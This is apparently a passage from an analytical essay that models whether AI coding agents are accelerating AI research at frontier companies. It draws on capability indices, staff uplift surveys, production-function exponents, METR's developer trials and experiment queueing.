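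The best score on an index can also accelerate when no company's progress does, because a fast-improving company can overtake the leader. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives a similar example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue has risen towards tenfold as Anthropic's share has increased. Comparing each company with its own past, as METR and Google DeepMind did, avoids this problem.

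Google DeepMind's finding is weaker evidence against acceleration than its heading suggests. The six months of scores can't distinguish a ratio of 1.3 from no change, so they don't rule out 1.3, which METR considers possible even for Anthropic. Google DeepMind also attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment, but that explanation depends largely on the judgement of its own staff.

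Within weeks, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* reports that he attributed the faster pace of its models to advances in recursive self-improvement. Google released several models after Argon, so both accounts could have been right when they were given. But the interview gave no figure for the size of the improvement, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes, so it is of little use for modelling.

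Part of the gap may also be real, because a company whose agents are better, or whose staff use them more, should get a larger speed-up. Nobody has measured the three companies with the same index, baseline and set of models, so we can't tell how much of the gap is real.

Even a common index would mostly draw on tests with clear goals and automatic scoring. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research tasks OpenAI's models could do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from such tests predicted. The pace of progress on a benchmark index could therefore double without an equally large gain in what the models contribute to research.

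### Separating algorithms from compute

The models in the earlier sections predict how fast algorithms improve, whereas a capability index also rises when companies train on more compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic chief science officer who published the loss figures, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders have typically overestimated their training compute. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

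Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute can be this important even when final training runs are modest, because a laboratory can use far more of it on the experiments that produce an algorithm than on training the final model with that algorithm.

His statement is also relevant to outside estimates. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combines capability scores with data on training compute and finds that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. Overestimating compute by the same factor every year would not change this rate. But if the overestimates have grown over time, the method attributes to compute some gains that came from algorithms, and the true rate is higher.

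Suppose the index rises by the sum of a contribution from compute and one from algorithms. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so suppose also that compute's contribution has stayed the same while the total doubled. All of the extra progress then comes from algorithms:

| Algorithms' share of earlier progress | Speed-up of algorithmic progress when the total doubles |
|---|---|
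| 100% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 3.0 |

The speed-up in algorithms is thus at least as large as the speed-up in the index. Kaplan's statement suggests values in the upper part of the table, where the two speed-ups are close.

### What the Anthropic figures imply about labour

If the pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to some power, the two headline figures for Anthropic determine that power:

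exponent = ln(acceleration) / ln(increase in labour) = ln 2 / ln 12 = 0.28

In the Cobb-Douglas model, this exponent is λ(1−γ), the duplication parameter times labour's weight in research effort. With λ = 0.75, labour's weight is 0.37. OpenAI's 2024 budget implies a similar weight of 0.41, with which the model would have predicted an acceleration of about 2.1 from twelve times the labour.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because plausible changes to the inputs change the exponent a lot. The table illustrates the method and does not estimate Anthropic's true exponent.

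| Assumption changed | Increase in labour | Acceleration | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Low end of METR's range | 12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| High end of METR's range | 12 | 3 | 0.44 |
| AI caused 80% of the extra progress | 12 | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| Staff had an uplift of 6 over most of the period | 6 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Staff already had an uplift of 1.3 in the baseline period | 9.2 | 2 | 0.31 |
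| The true uplift was 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.76 |

A mismatch in timing seriously weakens the comparison. The twelvefold uplift describes people using Anthropic's newest internal model in the autumn of 2026, but the faster progress covers a whole year. The designers of models that finished training in the summer had only weaker assistants. An estimator would need the average uplift across all staff who worked on each scored model, during the months they were developing it.

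The last row uses the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output, which gives an exponent of 0.76. That would mean experiments hardly matter, even with almost no duplication, so if 2.5 is right, something besides AI labour probably contributed to the doubling. For example, Anthropic's workforce and computing grew very quickly over the year. Steady growth in those inputs is already part of the earlier trend, but faster growth would explain some of the acceleration and lower the exponent. Harder ideas have the opposite effect, because they slow researchers down.

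Even perfect measurements of uplift and acceleration at one moment would not reveal whether progress is nearing a ceiling. A CES function with equal weights, ρ = −0.4 and λ = 0.75 also predicts a doubled pace from twelve times the labour. Its predictions only separate from those of the constant exponent later:

| Labour relative to no AI | Pace with a constant exponent of 0.28 | Pace with CES at ρ = −0.4 |
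|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 times | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 3.7 |

A ceiling of 3.7 is therefore compatible with METR finding no bottleneck at a doubled pace. After the next doubling of labour, the two forecasts would differ by less than 10%, which is far too little to detect when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

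### What OpenAI's staff would give up

To value AI labour, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

If both sacrifices are worth the same to the team as the agents, they must reduce research effort by the same amount. Under Cobb-Douglas with constant returns, where γ is the exponent on experiments:

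0.7^γ = 0.6^(1−γ)

Taking logarithms gives a γ of 0.59 and an exponent on labour of 0.41. Either sacrifice leaves 81% of the original research effort, so the agents raise research effort by a factor of 1/0.81, or 1.23. If they do this only by adding labour, the uplift per researcher is 1/0.6, or 1.67. With λ = 0.75, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 1.17.

The exponents match those implied by OpenAI's budget, and 1.17 is also the ratio between OpenAI's capability trend and Epoch AI's. Both matches are weak evidence. The exponents may match because staff take their company's existing mix of people and chips as a guide to what is valuable, and the capability ratio would be 2.2 with the older baseline.

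The calculation could be wrong for several reasons. The two medians may come from respondents with quite different views. A team that could choose whom to lose would let its least productive members go, so 40% of its headcount might supply only 25% of its labour. The exponent on labour would then be 0.55, and the agents would multiply research effort by only 1.17. Spare chips would distort the compute answer in the same way. Three months is also too short for a team to reorganise. Finally, the agents use compute, which respondents may not have counted in the 30%.

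Replacing Cobb-Douglas with a CES function hardly changes the result. At ρ = −0.4, the weight on experiments is 0.60 and the gain in research effort is 1.24. The survey can therefore help estimate the weights, but it provides almost no information about σ because the sacrifices are too small for substitution to matter much.

The uplift of 1.67 also gives a rough conversion rate for OpenAI's agents. If 5.7 agent-workdays add 0.67 of a researcher's daily work, it takes about 8.5 agent-workdays to match one researcher's day. Counting each agent-workday as a full researcher's day would put labour at 6.7 times its level without AI, which is four times the estimated uplift.

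The success rates lead to a similar figure under simple assumptions. Suppose a researcher used to divide their time equally among the five kinds of task in the earlier table. Agents would complete 48% of the work on average, and if their successes took no human time, the researcher would be 1.9 times as fast. But people have to find the failures, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. If each failure adds a fifth to the time a person needs for the task, the speed-up falls to 1.6. Real researchers divide their time differently, so this shows only that high success rates on some tasks are compatible with a modest overall speed-up.

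### Why individual uplift overstates acceleration

Uplifts of 1.67 at OpenAI and 12 at Anthropic can't both measure the same thing, even if one company has better agents. The difference between the questions probably matters a good deal. People asked to consider losing 40% of their colleagues have to think about what their team achieves, while people asked to rate their own productivity may think about how long their latest task would have taken by hand.

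People's judgements of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned tasks from 16 experienced open-source developers to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), and the developers overestimated the time it saved them by about 40 percentage points on average.

That result is out of date, because both the tools and how people use them have changed. METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR regards these figures as very weak evidence that probably understates the time saved, since the developers who gain most from AI increasingly refuse to work without it.

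Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and three to one hour each, so the whole list takes 66 hours instead of 100. If the developer holds back the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving is 10%, when the true saving is 34%. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection bias worse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

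METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding the tasks that suit AI best. But they would also stop developers from choosing different work when AI is available, which is part of how AI changes their output.

Self-reports are hard to interpret because people also use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question.

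If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, and value fell short of speed in the same proportion, their twelvefold uplift would correspond to a 5.6- to 8-fold increase in value. A doubled pace would then imply an exponent of 0.33 to 0.40 instead of 0.28.

Value is also hard to report accurately. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may have attracted people with unusually strong opinions.

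In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff surveys for their small samples, the way they framed questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Larger samples would not correct an error that all respondents share. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may find it easier to judge what a team produces.

Even accurate reports of AI's value would overstate how much it speeds up research if researchers have to wait for experiments. They can start other projects while they wait, but only if there is compute to run them.

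When everyone does this, the queue gets longer. Suppose a cluster runs one experiment at a time and can complete ten a day on average, with random arrivals and running times. If researchers submit eight experiments a day, each takes half a day on average, including the wait. If they submit 9.5, each takes two days. The cluster completes 19% more experiments, but the average time to get a result quadruples.

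OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, while METR foresaw no such limit at Anthropic within the next year. Waiting times would show which description fits a given laboratory. If experiments wait longer as agent use grows, much of the productivity that individual researchers gain is being lost to waiting. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. They could also publish the median wait for an experiment with little extra effort, which would let outsiders judge how much individual researchers' gains speed up research overall.
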